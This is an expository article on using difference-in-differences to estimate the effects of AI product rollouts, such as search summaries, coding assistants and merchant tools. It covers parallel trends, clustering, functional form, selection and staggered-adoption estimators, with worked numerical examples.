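# Measuring the effects of deployed AI products with difference-in-differences, and how far the conclusions depend on parallel trends

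## How difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a rollout

Difference-in-differences is a method for estimating the effect of an event on the people, firms or places it reached. It compares how outcomes change in a treated group, which the event reaches, and a control group, which it does not. The estimate is the change in the treated group's outcome minus the change in the control group's. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis used an early version in the 1840s. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes it as now the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

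Researchers use difference-in-differences to study AI products because companies often release them to some users before others. The event in these studies is a rollout, which is the release of a product to some users, places or firms on a known date, or to different ones on different dates. Those still without the product are the control group.

### Why simpler comparisons mislead

Comparing outcomes before and after a product's release captures the product's effect along with everything else that changed in the same months. In May 2024 Google began showing all its US users AI Overviews, machine-written answers that sit above the ordinary search links. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) counted the visits that search engines sent to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles. The monthly average per article fell 15.7%, from 4,222 in the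 five months before the release to 3,559 in the eight months from May. Visits to the German versions of the same articles also fell, by 10.8%, although Google did not make AI Overviews a default in the European Union until early 2025. If English traffic would have fallen by the same percentage without AI Overviews, most of its decline had other causes. English articles kept 84.3% of their traffic and German ones 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94.5%, which corresponds to the paper's estimate of a 5.45% loss.

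A hiring slump causes the same problem for research on jobs. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 firms around the January 2023 launch of the business version of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Technical hiring had begun to fall ten months before the launch. Even at firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

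Comparing users with non-users at a single date avoids that problem, but the two groups usually differed to begin with. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company, some of whom received an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. But the first group already resolved 2.0 an hour before getting the assistant, so 0.3 of the 0.8 gap was there from the start. Similarly, the firms that bought Copilot were larger than other firms and hired more even before its launch.

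A randomised experiment would deal with both problems, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average and the groups are compared over the same months. Companies often have practical reasons not to run one. At the software company, only two people ran the three-hour training sessions that agents had to complete, and the contract capped the number of licences. Managers picked who went first, mainly so that customers would not face long waits while a whole team was in training. Raymond and Dillon call such experiments across firms "generally infeasible".

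### Potential outcomes and the missing number

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to one of its two support teams. Period 0 is the last period before the rollout, and period 1 is the first after it. The figures are average chats resolved per agent per hour.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the assistant | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Team without it | 2.2 | 2.4 | +0.2 |
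| Difference | −0.2 | +0.2 | **+0.4** |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 chats an hour. To say what this is an estimate of, economists use potential outcomes. For agent $i$ in period $t$, write $Y_{i,t}(1)$ for the agent's result if the company provides the assistant in period 1, and $Y_{i,t}(0)$ for the result if it does not. Each agent lives through only one of these histories. Let $D_i = 1$ mark the agents who got the assistant. The average effect on the treated is the mean difference, among those agents, between what happened and what would have happened without it:

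$$E[Y_{i,1}(1) \mid D_i = 1] \;-\; E[Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 1]$$

Here $E$ means "average" and the vertical bar means "among". The first term is 2.6, from the table. The second is the average the first team would have had in period 1 without the assistant. Nobody can observe that, so any method has to rely on an assumption to estimate it.

Baker and colleagues set out three ways to estimate what the first team's average would have been without the assistant. A before-after comparison assumes it would have stayed at 2.0, which gives an effect of 0.6. A comparison of the two teams in period 1 assumes it would have matched the second team's 2.4, which gives an effect of 0.2. Difference-in-differences adds the second team's gain of 0.2 to the first team's starting average of 2.0, which gives 2.2 without the assistant and an effect of 0.4. This estimate is therefore not biased by a permanent gap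 between the teams or by a change common to both. But it requires parallel trends, the assumption that without the product the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount.

Now suppose the first team had many recent hires who were still learning the job, and would have gained 0.5 anyway. The missing number is then 2.5 and the true effect is 0.1. The other 0.3 of the estimate is how much more the first team would have gained than the second without the rollout. We can't detect this from the table, because the four averages are the same in both cases. Here, simply comparing the two teams in period 1 gives 0.2, which is closer to the true effect than the difference-in-differences estimate.

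The average effect on the treated also describes only those who got the product. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more chats an hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. If managers had given the assistant to agents with a different mix of skill levels, the average effect would have been different, even with the same software.

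### The same estimate as a regression

Published studies rarely subtract four averages by hand. They usually fit an equation of this form:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta \, \text{AI}_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The variable $\text{AI}_{i,t}$ equals 1 when agent $i$ has the assistant in period $t$ and 0 otherwise. Each agent gets a constant $\alpha_i$, called a unit fixed effect, and each period gets a constant $\lambda_t$, called a period fixed effect. The remainder $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. In *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of AI use across the branches of one firm, employee fixed effects absorb stable differences such as job role or a general inclination to use AI, and month fixed effects absorb shocks common to the whole firm, such as seasonal demand.

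In the example, if the period constant is 0 in period 0, the second team's average constant is 2.2, and the team's rise from 2.2 to 2.4 makes the period 1 constant 0.2. The first team's average constant is 2.0. Its observed 2.6 in period 1 must equal 2.0 + 0.2 + β, so β is 0.4. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that β matches the difference-in-differences estimate exactly when there are two groups and two periods, with the same agents in both. The match becomes unreliable when users receive the product at several dates.

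Including a constant for each agent can change the estimate substantially. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled only for calendar month and location, they estimated that the assistant added 0.47 resolved chats an hour. The estimate fell to 0.30, or 15% of the average before the rollout, after they added a constant for each agent and then controlled for months of experience. Differences between agents and in their time on the job therefore accounted for more than a third of the first estimate.

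The estimate also depends on how researchers weight the units they compare. Baker and colleagues estimated what a 2014 expansion of public health insurance did to death rates in US counties. When they counted every county equally, which gives the effect for the average county, they found a rise of 0.1 deaths per 100,000 adults. When they weighted counties by population, which gives the effect for the average adult, they found a fall of 2.6. Raymond and Dillon count every firm equally, so their results describe the typical corporate customer and could differ for the typical programmer.

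### Standard errors and clustering

An estimate of 0.4 could be partly due to chance. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. The simplest formula for the standard error treats every row of data as independent. If each team has 50 agents and the company records their results monthly for a year, there are 1,200 rows, but an agent who is quick in March is usually quick in April as well. Treating these rows as independent overstates the evidence and tends to make the standard error too small.

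Clustered standard errors correct for this by allowing any correlation among one agent's rows and assuming only that different agents are independent. Roth and colleagues recommend clustering at the level at which treatment was independently assigned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cluster by agent because agents on the same team received access at different times, and their result holds when they cluster by team or office location instead.

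In the worked example, the company assigned the assistant by team, so the comparison has only two teams, one of them treated. No formula can estimate from a single treated team how much teams vary by chance, however many agents the team has. Studies that compare countries have the same problem. The Wikipedia data contain half a million article pairs but only one switch, in one country. Baker and colleagues describe a defensible alternative, clustering at the lower level and treating shocks to a whole state (here, a whole team) as possible violations of parallel trends. The standard error then excludes those shocks, but they can still bias the estimate. If the first team would have gained 0.5 even without the assistant, more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

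### Where the control group comes from

AI rollouts supply control groups in several ways, and it matters a great deal who or what decided which users got the product.

In the customer-support case, agents within one firm gained access at different times because training slots and licences were limited. The firm in *When Less Is More* staged a rule change, halving the number of AI queries it required of employees from 200 to 100 at some branches before others. Timing can also differ between firms. Raymond and Dillon use the dates on which firms were due to review their existing GitHub contracts, a convenient time to add Copilot. Firms had scheduled these reviews before Copilot existed, so their hiring plans for 2023 are unlikely to have influenced the dates.

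The comparison of English with German Wikipedia was possible because of release by country. A country can also lose access. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy, which banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and later let it return, with developers in France and Portugal. In both cases, a government or a company decided who had access, rather than individual users, but the estimate for Italy also includes the effects of anything else that happened there that spring.

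Sometimes a product rule excludes part of the market. Google's content policy keeps sexually explicit Reddit forums out of AI Overviews, while ordinary search still lists them. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) use those forums as the control group and estimate that AI Overviews raised daily comments in the other forums by 12.0%. The rule is clear and the forums did not choose it, but it sorts them by subject, and interest in different subjects can change differently for reasons unrelated to AI Overviews.

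Voluntary adoption is the most common source of comparison groups and the weakest, because users choose whether to adopt. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI, two coding agents, in the second week of January 2026 with engineers who never used either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers developers at a company that had ordered its staff to adopt AI tools. It takes the change in each developer's output after they started using AI and subtracts the change among developers whose use stayed the same. This accounts for lasting differences in productivity between developers, but if a developer picks up a new tool at the start of a busy project, the project's effect on output can still be counted as the tool's.

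### The effect of access and the effect of use

A rollout most directly measures the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being given access to a product, whether or not the person uses it. Suppose only half of the first support team ever opened the assistant. If parallel trends holds, 0.4 is still the average effect of access across the whole team, including agents who never opened it. If access does nothing for those agents, the whole gain comes from the half who did open it, and the average effect of use among them is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

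The effect of having access to an AI tool can be much smaller than the effect of using it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents for four weeks. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used it. Access cut the time agents needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The estimated effects of use were roughly four times as large, a 27.6% reduction in time and a 0.184-point increase in ratings.

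Agents with lower past ratings used the tool more, so comparing users with non-users inside the treated group would have reintroduced the selection problem. Ni and colleagues instead divide the effect of access by the amount of use it produced. This assumes that access affects outcomes only through use. They checked the assumption on agents who had access but never used the tool, and found no significant change in these agents' main outcomes. The resulting larger estimates describe a move from using the assistant in no chats to using it in every chat. Only 6.2% of the agents with access used it in every chat, so for most of them the estimate is an extrapolation.

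The estimated effect on hiring depends on whether we measure access or use. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, a scheduled contract review lowered technical hiring from about 55 people a quarter to 51. That average includes many firms that came out of a review without Copilot or would have bought it by then anyway. For the firms that adopted because of the review, the estimated fall is from 55 to 39. The effect of access is more useful to an executive deciding whether to offer a tool, because it counts the people who will ignore it, while the effect of use is more informative about the technology itself.

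The Wikipedia estimate also measures the effect of access, and it is diluted because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed an AI Overview for only some searches. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that if the summaries changed traffic in the same direction everywhere they appeared, the loss among searches that displayed one was larger than 5.45%.

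## What parallel trends assumes and how AI rollouts break it

Roth and colleagues state the parallel trends assumption in terms of potential outcomes:

$$E[Y_{i,1}(0) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid D_i = 1] \;=\; E[Y_{i,1}(0) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid D_i = 0]$$

The left side is the treated group's average change without the product, and the right side is the control group's. The left side minus the right side is the differential trend, δ. Parallel trends means δ is zero.

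### How a differential trend biases the estimate

Treated units had the product in period 1 and not in period 0, while control units never had it, so:

$$\text{Estimate} = E[Y_{i,1}(1) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid D_i = 1] - E[Y_{i,1}(0) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid D_i = 0]$$

Now subtract the treated group's missing average, $E[Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 1]$, and add it back. Rearranging gives:

$$\text{Estimate} = \underbrace{E[Y_{i,1}(1) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 1]}_{\text{average effect on the treated}} + \underbrace{E[Y_{i,1}(0) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid D_i = 1] - E[Y_{i,1}(0) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid D_i = 0]}_{\delta}$$

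The estimate therefore equals the true effect plus δ. For the support team full of recent hires, the estimate of 0.4 chats an hour was a true effect of 0.1 plus a differential trend of 0.3.

Parallel trends allows the two groups to start at different levels. A company can give its assistant to its permanently better agents, those with the highest $\alpha_i$ in the previous section's regression equation, because $\alpha_i$ cancels when we take changes. But, as Roth and colleagues point out, who gets the assistant must be unrelated, on average, to the shifting part $\varepsilon_{i,t}$. Equal starting levels also don't guarantee parallel trends, since two teams can both average 2.0 chats an hour while one of them is improving much faster.

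### Levels, logs and percentages

Although groups may start at different levels, the result can then depend on the units of measurement. Suppose a small website gets an AI product and a large one does not:

| | Visits before | Visits after | Change | Change in natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated site | 10 | 15 | +5 | +0.41 |
| Control site | 100 | 140 | +40 | +0.34 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | **−35** | **+0.07** |

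In levels, the product seems to have reduced visits to the treated site by 35. In logs, it seems to have raised them by about 7%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the product. The one in levels assumes that the small treated site would have gained 40 visits, as the large control site did, and reached 50. The one in logs assumes that it would have grown by the same 40% as the control site and reached 14, which is far more believable for web traffic. If the control site had instead fallen from 100 visits to 60, the calculation in levels would imply that the treated site would have had −30 visits without the product.

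Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends holds in levels, logs and every other order-preserving scale at once only if the whole distribution of untreated outcomes shifts in the same way in both groups. This happens if treatment is as good as random, if neither group's distribution would have changed over time, or if the population is a mixture of people for whom one or the other is true. In their mixture example, half the workers are young, with earnings that rise identically in both groups, and half are older, with earnings that differ between the groups but stay constant. Average earnings then rise by 10.47 and average log earnings by 0.50 in each group, despite different starting levels.

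Researchers can sometimes show that parallel trends does not hold in every scale. They take the treated group's distribution before the rollout and add the control group's change at each value of the outcome. If the result implies a negative number of people at any value, the condition fails. Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to US states that raised their minimum wage. For 2007 to 2015, it implied a negative share of people earning about $5 to $7 an hour, and they rejected the condition (p < 0.001). For 2010 to 2015, they could not reject it (p = 0.29), but that does not prove that the choice of units is harmless.

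When the choice between levels and logs matters, it should depend on the question and on how outcomes normally change. Levels suit a question about amounts, such as extra chats per agent, when other changes would add about the same amount to each group's outcome. Logs suit a question about the typical unit's percentage change, when other changes would multiply each group's outcome by about the same factor. However, the log of zero is undefined, and many small merchants have months with no sales. Adding 1 before taking logs avoids this problem, but the estimate then depends on whether sales are measured in yuan or thousands of yuan.

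A Poisson model, which the Wikipedia study used, allows zeros. It assumes that the groups' averages, rather than their average logs, would have changed by the same percentage:

$$E[Y_{i,t}] = \exp(\alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta \, \text{AI}_{i,t})$$

The percentage effect is $\exp(\beta) - 1$. Large units count for more in the Poisson model than in a regression on logs. Suppose one treated merchant goes from 10 orders to 20, another stays at 1,000, and the control group does not change. The average change in logs is 0.35, or about 41%. The Poisson estimate is 1%, because total orders rose from 1,010 to 1,020. A platform interested in its total sales would want the Poisson estimate, while someone asking what AI does for the typical merchant would want the one from logs.

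The problem largely disappears if the groups start out alike. Callaway, Dyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Parallel Trends*, recommend searching for "close comparison groups", whose outcomes just before the rollout have the same distribution as the treated group's. With such a group, comparing outcomes after the rollout correctly estimates the effect under parallel trends and under several rival assumptions, so researchers need not know which assumption holds. However, such a group may not exist.

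### Anticipation, spillovers and other AI tools

The derivation above also took for granted that the rollout did not affect the treated group before it happened and never affected the control group. Economists call these assumptions no anticipation and no spillovers. If they fail, two more terms enter:

$$\text{Estimate} = \text{average effect on the treated} + \delta - a - s$$

Here $a$ is the average effect of the coming rollout on the treated group in period 0, and $s$ is the average effect of the rollout on the control group in period 1.

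Suppose training agents to use an assistant takes them away from customers during period 0 and lowers their average by 0.1 chats an hour. Then $a$ is −0.1, and the estimate is 0.1 too high because the baseline is artificially low. Anticipation can also make an estimated effect too small. A firm that has decided to buy a coding assistant might leave vacancies unfilled in the months before it arrives, so part of the fall in hiring would come before period 1 and be left out of the estimate.

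Spillovers can also push the estimate either way. If agents with the assistant pass its best replies on to colleagues without it, the control group improves and the estimate is too low. Competition between sellers makes the estimate too high. Suppose an AI tool brings one merchant 10 extra orders, all taken from a merchant in the control group. Difference-in-differences gives 10 − (−10) = 20, although the first merchant gained only 10 orders and total orders did not change.

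Control groups can also start using other AI tools on their own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50–60%. If a study of such firms counts everyone without the product being studied as untreated, its control group will include many AI users.

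Suppose an assistant adds 0.4 chats an hour compared with using no AI. In period 1, half of the control agents quietly start using a public chatbot that adds 0.2 chats an hour for each of them. The control average rises by 0.1, so the estimate falls to 0.3. This is too low as an estimate of what the assistant adds compared with no AI. But if half of the treated agents would also have used the chatbot without the assistant, 0.3 is what the assistant added to the tools people could already get. A study of a late rollout can therefore find almost no effect simply because the control group found a substitute.

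### Which reasons for adopting are compatible with parallel trends

When users choose for themselves, parallel trends depends on why some adopted and others did not. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, derived what each kind of reason requires. Let $\omega_i$ stand for everything that influences unit $i$'s decision, apart from pure chance. Parallel trends holds for every possible decision rule based on $\omega_i$ only if $\omega_i$ does not predict how the outcome would have changed without the product:

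$$E[Y_{i,1}(0) - Y_{i,0}(0) \mid \omega_i] = E[Y_{i,1}(0) - Y_{i,0}(0)]$$

Parallel trends could still hold for a particular rule if two biases happened to cancel, but a researcher could hardly defend a study by assuming that they do. The table applies the condition to merchants deciding whether to adopt an AI tool.

| Why merchants adopt | What parallel trends requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
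| A lasting trait, such as size or skill | The trait does not predict growth without the tool | Large merchants adopt more and were already growing faster |
| A good or bad recent month | The recent change persists in full, on average | Merchants adopt in a slump that would have ended anyway |
| A large expected gain from the tool | The expected gain does not predict growth without the tool | Merchants expect to gain because a new product line is about to bring in orders |
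| Knowledge of what is coming | Every merchant would have changed by the same amount | Merchants adopt just before a busy season that others will not have |

Nearly every real dataset fails the requirement in the last row. Researchers can test it by checking whether all control units changed by the same amount, and the changes almost always differ. Ghanem and colleagues conclude that anyone using difference-in-differences has to assume some limits on why users adopt, and so needs to know something about how users decide.

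Adoption after a temporary dip is an old problem in research on job training, because people often sign up after their earnings fall. Ghanem and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bias when adoption depends only on events up to period 0. Let ρ be the share of a unit's distance from the average that carries over into the next period. Then:

$$\delta = (\rho - 1) \times (\text{treated average} - \text{control average in period 0})$$

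Suppose all merchants normally sell 100,000 yuan a month. Some fall to 80,000 in period 0 and respond by adopting an AI tool, while the rest stay at 100,000. If half of a shortfall normally persists, ρ is 0.5 and the adopters would have recovered to 90,000 without the tool. The formula gives δ = (0.5 − 1) × (80,000 − 100,000) = 10,000, so a tool with no effect would appear to add 10,000 yuan a month. The bias would be zero only if the whole shortfall persisted.

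Adoption during a growth spurt can bias the estimate in either direction. If adopters have reached 120,000 yuan and would have slipped back to 110,000, δ is −10,000, which hides part of any real gain. If they would have gone on to 130,000, ρ is 1.5 and δ is +10,000. Continued growth is a real possibility for AI products. McElheran and colleagues (2025) note that larger firms lead in adopting AI, but that high-growth startups are also markedly inclined to use it. Sales from earlier periods can show that a spurt was under way, but not whether it would have lasted.

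The formula also explains why researchers try to make the two groups similar. If there is no gap between them in period 0, the value of ρ doesn't matter. Ghanem and colleagues re-examined a US job-training programme that has a randomised experiment as a benchmark. Without adjustment for participants' characteristics, the two groups' earnings before the training were far apart, and the difference-in-differences estimate was far from the experimental result. Adjusting narrowed the earnings gap and reduced the bias.

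### Small merchants on a Chinese platform

In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied voluntary adoption of AI tools at a leading Chinese e-commerce platform. In March 2024, the platform began testing an AI system inside the software that merchants use to run their shops. It launched tools that generate listing titles, images and videos in April, and added tools for customer service, promotions and finding suppliers in July. Every merchant could use the system, free for one month and then for 99 yuan (about $14) a month. The control group therefore consists of merchants who could have used the tools but did not adopt them.

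Barwick and colleagues compared adopters with matched non-adopters, using monthly records from October 2023 to July 2025. Among merchants with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), they estimate that adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%, so sales per order rose by about 3%. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* that profits may not have risen as much, since merchants also pay for advertising, fulfilment and returns.

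Matching can remove bias from the characteristics it balances, such as size, and a smaller gap in earlier sales leaves less room for a rebound to distort the estimate. But matching on a single month can mislead. Suppose an adopter who normally sells 120,000 yuan a month has one bad month at 100,000. A merchant who always sells 100,000 looks like a perfect match in that month, but the adopter's sales will recover while the other merchant's stay at 100,000. Matching on several months makes this mistake less likely, but it cannot balance merchants' plans. A merchant who decides to expand may subscribe to the AI system, buy advertising and add products all in the same month, while one who is losing interest in the shop does none of these things.

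Sales before adoption provide a further check. The records begin five months before testing, so established merchants have at least that much sales history without the system. Those months could show whether adopters' sales were already growing faster than those of their matches, but not whether a merchant began expanding in the month it adopted.

Barwick and colleagues also report that instrumental-variable estimates confirm their results. An instrumental variable changes the chance of adoption but has no other connection with the outcome. In the Copilot study, the contract-review dates were the instrument. With a valid instrument, the estimate relies only on adoption that the instrument caused, so merchants who adopt because they are expanding no longer bias it. But researchers cannot prove from sales data that an instrument is valid. For instance, the adoption rate in a merchant's product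 category would be a poor instrument if rising demand in that category increased both adoption and sales.

Even a perfect instrument would not correct for sales that adopters take from non-adopters. If matched non-adopters lost 5% of their sales this way, the adopters' own gain would be 44% rather than the estimated 51.6%. Barwick and colleagues argue that AI expanded the market, because sales, entry by new merchants and the number of new products all rose more in categories where buyers and sellers had lacked information. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to have come from rivals, but some of it could have. Outside AI tools would make the estimate too low, because a merchant who writes listings with a separate chatbot and never uses the platform's system counts as a non-adopter.

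The other changes among adopters fit more than one explanation. They introduced products faster and reached more customers, but merchants who had already decided to expand could do both without AI. They spent less staff time per order, which could also happen when the same staff handle more orders. Gains were largest for merchants whose costs had been highest relative to sales, as expected if AI cuts the cost of routine work. But a temporary fall in sales also raises that ratio, and sales then tend to recover even without AI. Expansion plans alone less easily explain why gains were larger in markets where demand is difficult to predict.

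Randomised experiments at a cross-border retail platform found smaller effects. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), whose first two authors also worked on the merchant study, reports effects on sales ranging from none detectable to 16.3%, depending on the task for which the platform used AI. If AI also raised the small merchants' sales by 16.3%, an estimate of 51.6% would require adopters' sales to have grown about 30% more than their matches' even without AI, a large difference in trend between matched groups. But the experiments measured tasks separately, while the merchants received tools for six business functions, and three separate gains of 16.3% would compound to 57%. The experiments therefore make a positive effect more believable but don't settle whether it is as large as 51.6%.

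## Rollouts that reach different users at different times

Economists call the units that receive a product in the same period a cohort. When there are several cohorts, the ordinary regression with a constant for each unit and each period can give a badly wrong estimate of the product's effect, even if parallel trends holds exactly.

### How users who already have the product distort the estimate

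Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to an early team in period 1 and to a late team in period 2. Without the assistant, each agent on both teams would have resolved 10 chats a day in every period. The assistant adds 1 chat a day per agent in a team's first period with it and 3 in the second, once agents have learned to use it well.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 10 | 11 | 13 |
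| Late team | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Between periods 0 and 1, only the early team gets the assistant. The early team gains 1 chat and the late team gains nothing, so the comparison correctly gives 1. Between periods 1 and 2, only the late team's access changes, so the regression uses the early team as a control group. The late team gains 1 chat and the early team gains 2, so the comparison gives 1 − 2 = −1, although every effect is positive. The calculation subtracts the early team's gain as if the late team would have had the same gain without the assistant, but the assistant caused that gain.

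Roth and colleagues credit Andrew Goodman-Bacon with showing that the regression estimate is a weighted average of such two-group comparisons. Here the weights are equal, so averaging 1 and −1 gives an estimated effect of 0, although the three true effects (1, 3 and 1) average 1.67. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call comparisons with already-treated units "forbidden comparisons".

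The same problem shows up as a negative weight on some of the effects. The regression weights each outcome in proportion to the gap between $\text{AI}_{i,t}$, which is 1 when a team has the assistant, and a prediction of it:

$$\widehat{\text{AI}}_{i,t} = \overline{\text{AI}}_i + \overline{\text{AI}}_t - \overline{\text{AI}}$$

The terms on the right are the share of periods in which team $i$ has the assistant, the share of teams that have it in period $t$, and the share across all teams and periods. For the early team in period 2, the prediction is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. The actual value is 1, so the gap is negative, and a larger effect in that period lowers the estimate. Dividing each gap by the sum of the squared gaps, which is 1/3, gives the weights:

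$$\beta = (1 \times 1) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1\right) = 0$$

If the early team's effect had grown to 4 instead of 3, β would be −0.5. Roth and colleagues explain that negative weights tend to fall on early adopters late in the study, so long-run effects are the most likely to be weighted negatively.

A control group that never gets the product reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily remove it. If we add a third team of the same size that never gets the assistant, the regression estimate rises from 0 to 1, which is still too low because the early team's effect of 3 now has a weight of zero.

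Effects that fade push the estimate the other way. If the early team's effect had fallen from 3 to 1, subtracting the early team's change from the late team's would give 1 − (−2) = 3. Borusyak and colleagues found this in research on how much of their tax rebates US households spend. The extra spending faded within weeks, and the usual regression put negative weights on some of the later effects. Correcting this roughly halved the estimate.

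Comparisons with early adopters add no bias if the effect is the same for every cohort and never changes. A constant effect is hard to assume for an AI product, because users often get better at using it and companies keep updating the underlying models.

### Three ways to repair the estimate

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each cohort in each period, which they call a group-time average treatment effect. For the cohort that gets the product in period $g$, the estimated effect in period $t$ is:

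$$\widehat{\text{ATT}}(g,t) = (\bar{Y}_{g,t} - \bar{Y}_{g,g-1}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,t} - \bar{Y}_{C,g-1})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{g,t}$ is the cohort's average outcome, $g-1$ is the last period before the cohort got the product, and $C$ is a control group that still lacks the product in period $t$. Suppose the third team stays at 8 chats a day throughout. The early team's effect in period 2 is then (13 − 10) − (8 − 8) = 3, and the late team's is (11 − 10) − (8 − 8) = 1. Without the third team, there would be no control group in period 2, so the method would give no estimate for that period, though the ordinary regression would still produce one.

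Researchers can limit the control group to units that never get the product, or also include units that don't have it yet. If they use only never-treated units, parallel trends must hold between each cohort and those controls from the last period before that cohort gets access. Adding later cohorts makes the control group larger, but parallel trends must then hold for those cohorts too, starting from the last period before anyone got the product. Researchers can also leave out the never-treated units, which helps if those units are unusual, such as firms that refuse to use AI.

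The separate effects still need averaging, and the result depends on how they are averaged. In the example, only the early team has had the assistant for two periods. If managers had given it first to the agents who would benefit most, the average effect would seem to grow with time partly because the agents in the average had changed. For this situation, Callaway and Sant'Anna propose averaging each cohort's effects over time first and then across cohorts.

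Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham (2021) addressed the same problem in event-study regressions, which estimate an effect for each period before and after access and are usually plotted. They showed that if cohorts' effects follow different paths, the estimate for one period can pick up effects from other periods. Estimates for periods before access can then differ from zero even when parallel trends holds. Their method estimates each cohort's path separately and then weights the cohorts by size. If 30 early agents gain 1 chat each in their first period and 10 late agents gain 2 each, the first-period effect is (30 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 1.25. The controls are the never-treated units or, if there are none, the last cohort to get the product.

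The imputation method of Borusyak and colleagues has three steps:

1. Fit the unit and period constants using only observations without the product, including those from cohorts that get it later.
2. Add the relevant constants to predict what each treated unit's outcome would have been without the product, and subtract this prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Average the resulting effects with whatever weights suit the question.

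For the early team in period 2, the prediction is 10 and the actual figure is 13, so the effect is again 3.

| Method | Control units | Baseline before access | Where parallel trends must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-time effects | Never treated, or all not yet treated | Last period before access | Between the groups compared, from just before access onwards |
| Cohort-weighted event study | Never treated, or the last cohort if there are none | Last period before access | Between each cohort and that control group |
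| Imputation | All units while they lack the product | All periods before access | Between all groups in all periods |

Using every earlier period can make imputation more precise. In simulations by Borusyak and colleagues, the other methods' estimates varied 1.3 to 3.6 times as much. The advantage shrinks when a unit's outcomes are strongly correlated over time, because older periods then add little information. But imputation is more sensitive to a slow drift between the groups. Roth and colleagues point out that a steady difference in trends builds up for longer when the baseline is further in the past.

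All three methods remove the forbidden comparisons, but they still rely on parallel trends. They estimate effects separately for each cohort, so researchers can check how sensitive each cohort's result is to a differential trend.

### When software packages disagree

The choice of software can also change the estimate. Cunningham (2026), in *Six Packages, One Estimator*, ran six packages that implement the Callaway and Sant'Anna method on the same data on homicide rates in Brazilian municipalities that opened mental-health centres at different dates. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the 96 scripts, one for each combination of the six packages and 16 sets of control variables.

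With no control variables, the six packages gave nearly identical estimates, from 0.3105 to 0.3122. With one control variable, a population measure with values around 10 billion, five of the packages gave estimates between 0.45 and 1.15. The widely used R package `did` returned an effect of exactly zero in nine of the 16 specifications, without a warning. The sixth package failed on most specifications, also without a warning.

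The packages differ because, with control variables, the method has to combine a model of which units get the product with a model of how outcomes would change without it. Fitting them means solving equations that mix numbers near 10 billion with numbers below 1, which can lose precision because computers store only 15 or 16 significant digits. Rescaling every variable to the same range removed the zeros, but the largest estimates were still about twice the smallest in some specifications. A few municipalities had such extreme populations that their predicted probability of opening a centre was close to 0 or 1, and the packages handle such cases differently. Estimates differed by less than 0.08 in the three specifications that had control variables but not the population measure.

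Some of this disagreement comes from the packages' default settings, not faulty code. The two Stata packages use a different weighting formula from the others, and one R package fits its models by machine learning. Readers of a published study would rarely know which version produced the result. Cunningham recommends that researchers first check that packages agree without control variables, rescale any control variables they add, and report the package and version they used.

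### The rollout in *Generative AI at Work*

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) studied a staggered rollout of this kind, in which customer-support agents received an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. After a small pilot in August 2020, most agents who received the assistant got it that autumn and winter. Managers staggered the training within teams, so the average share of a team's active agents with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

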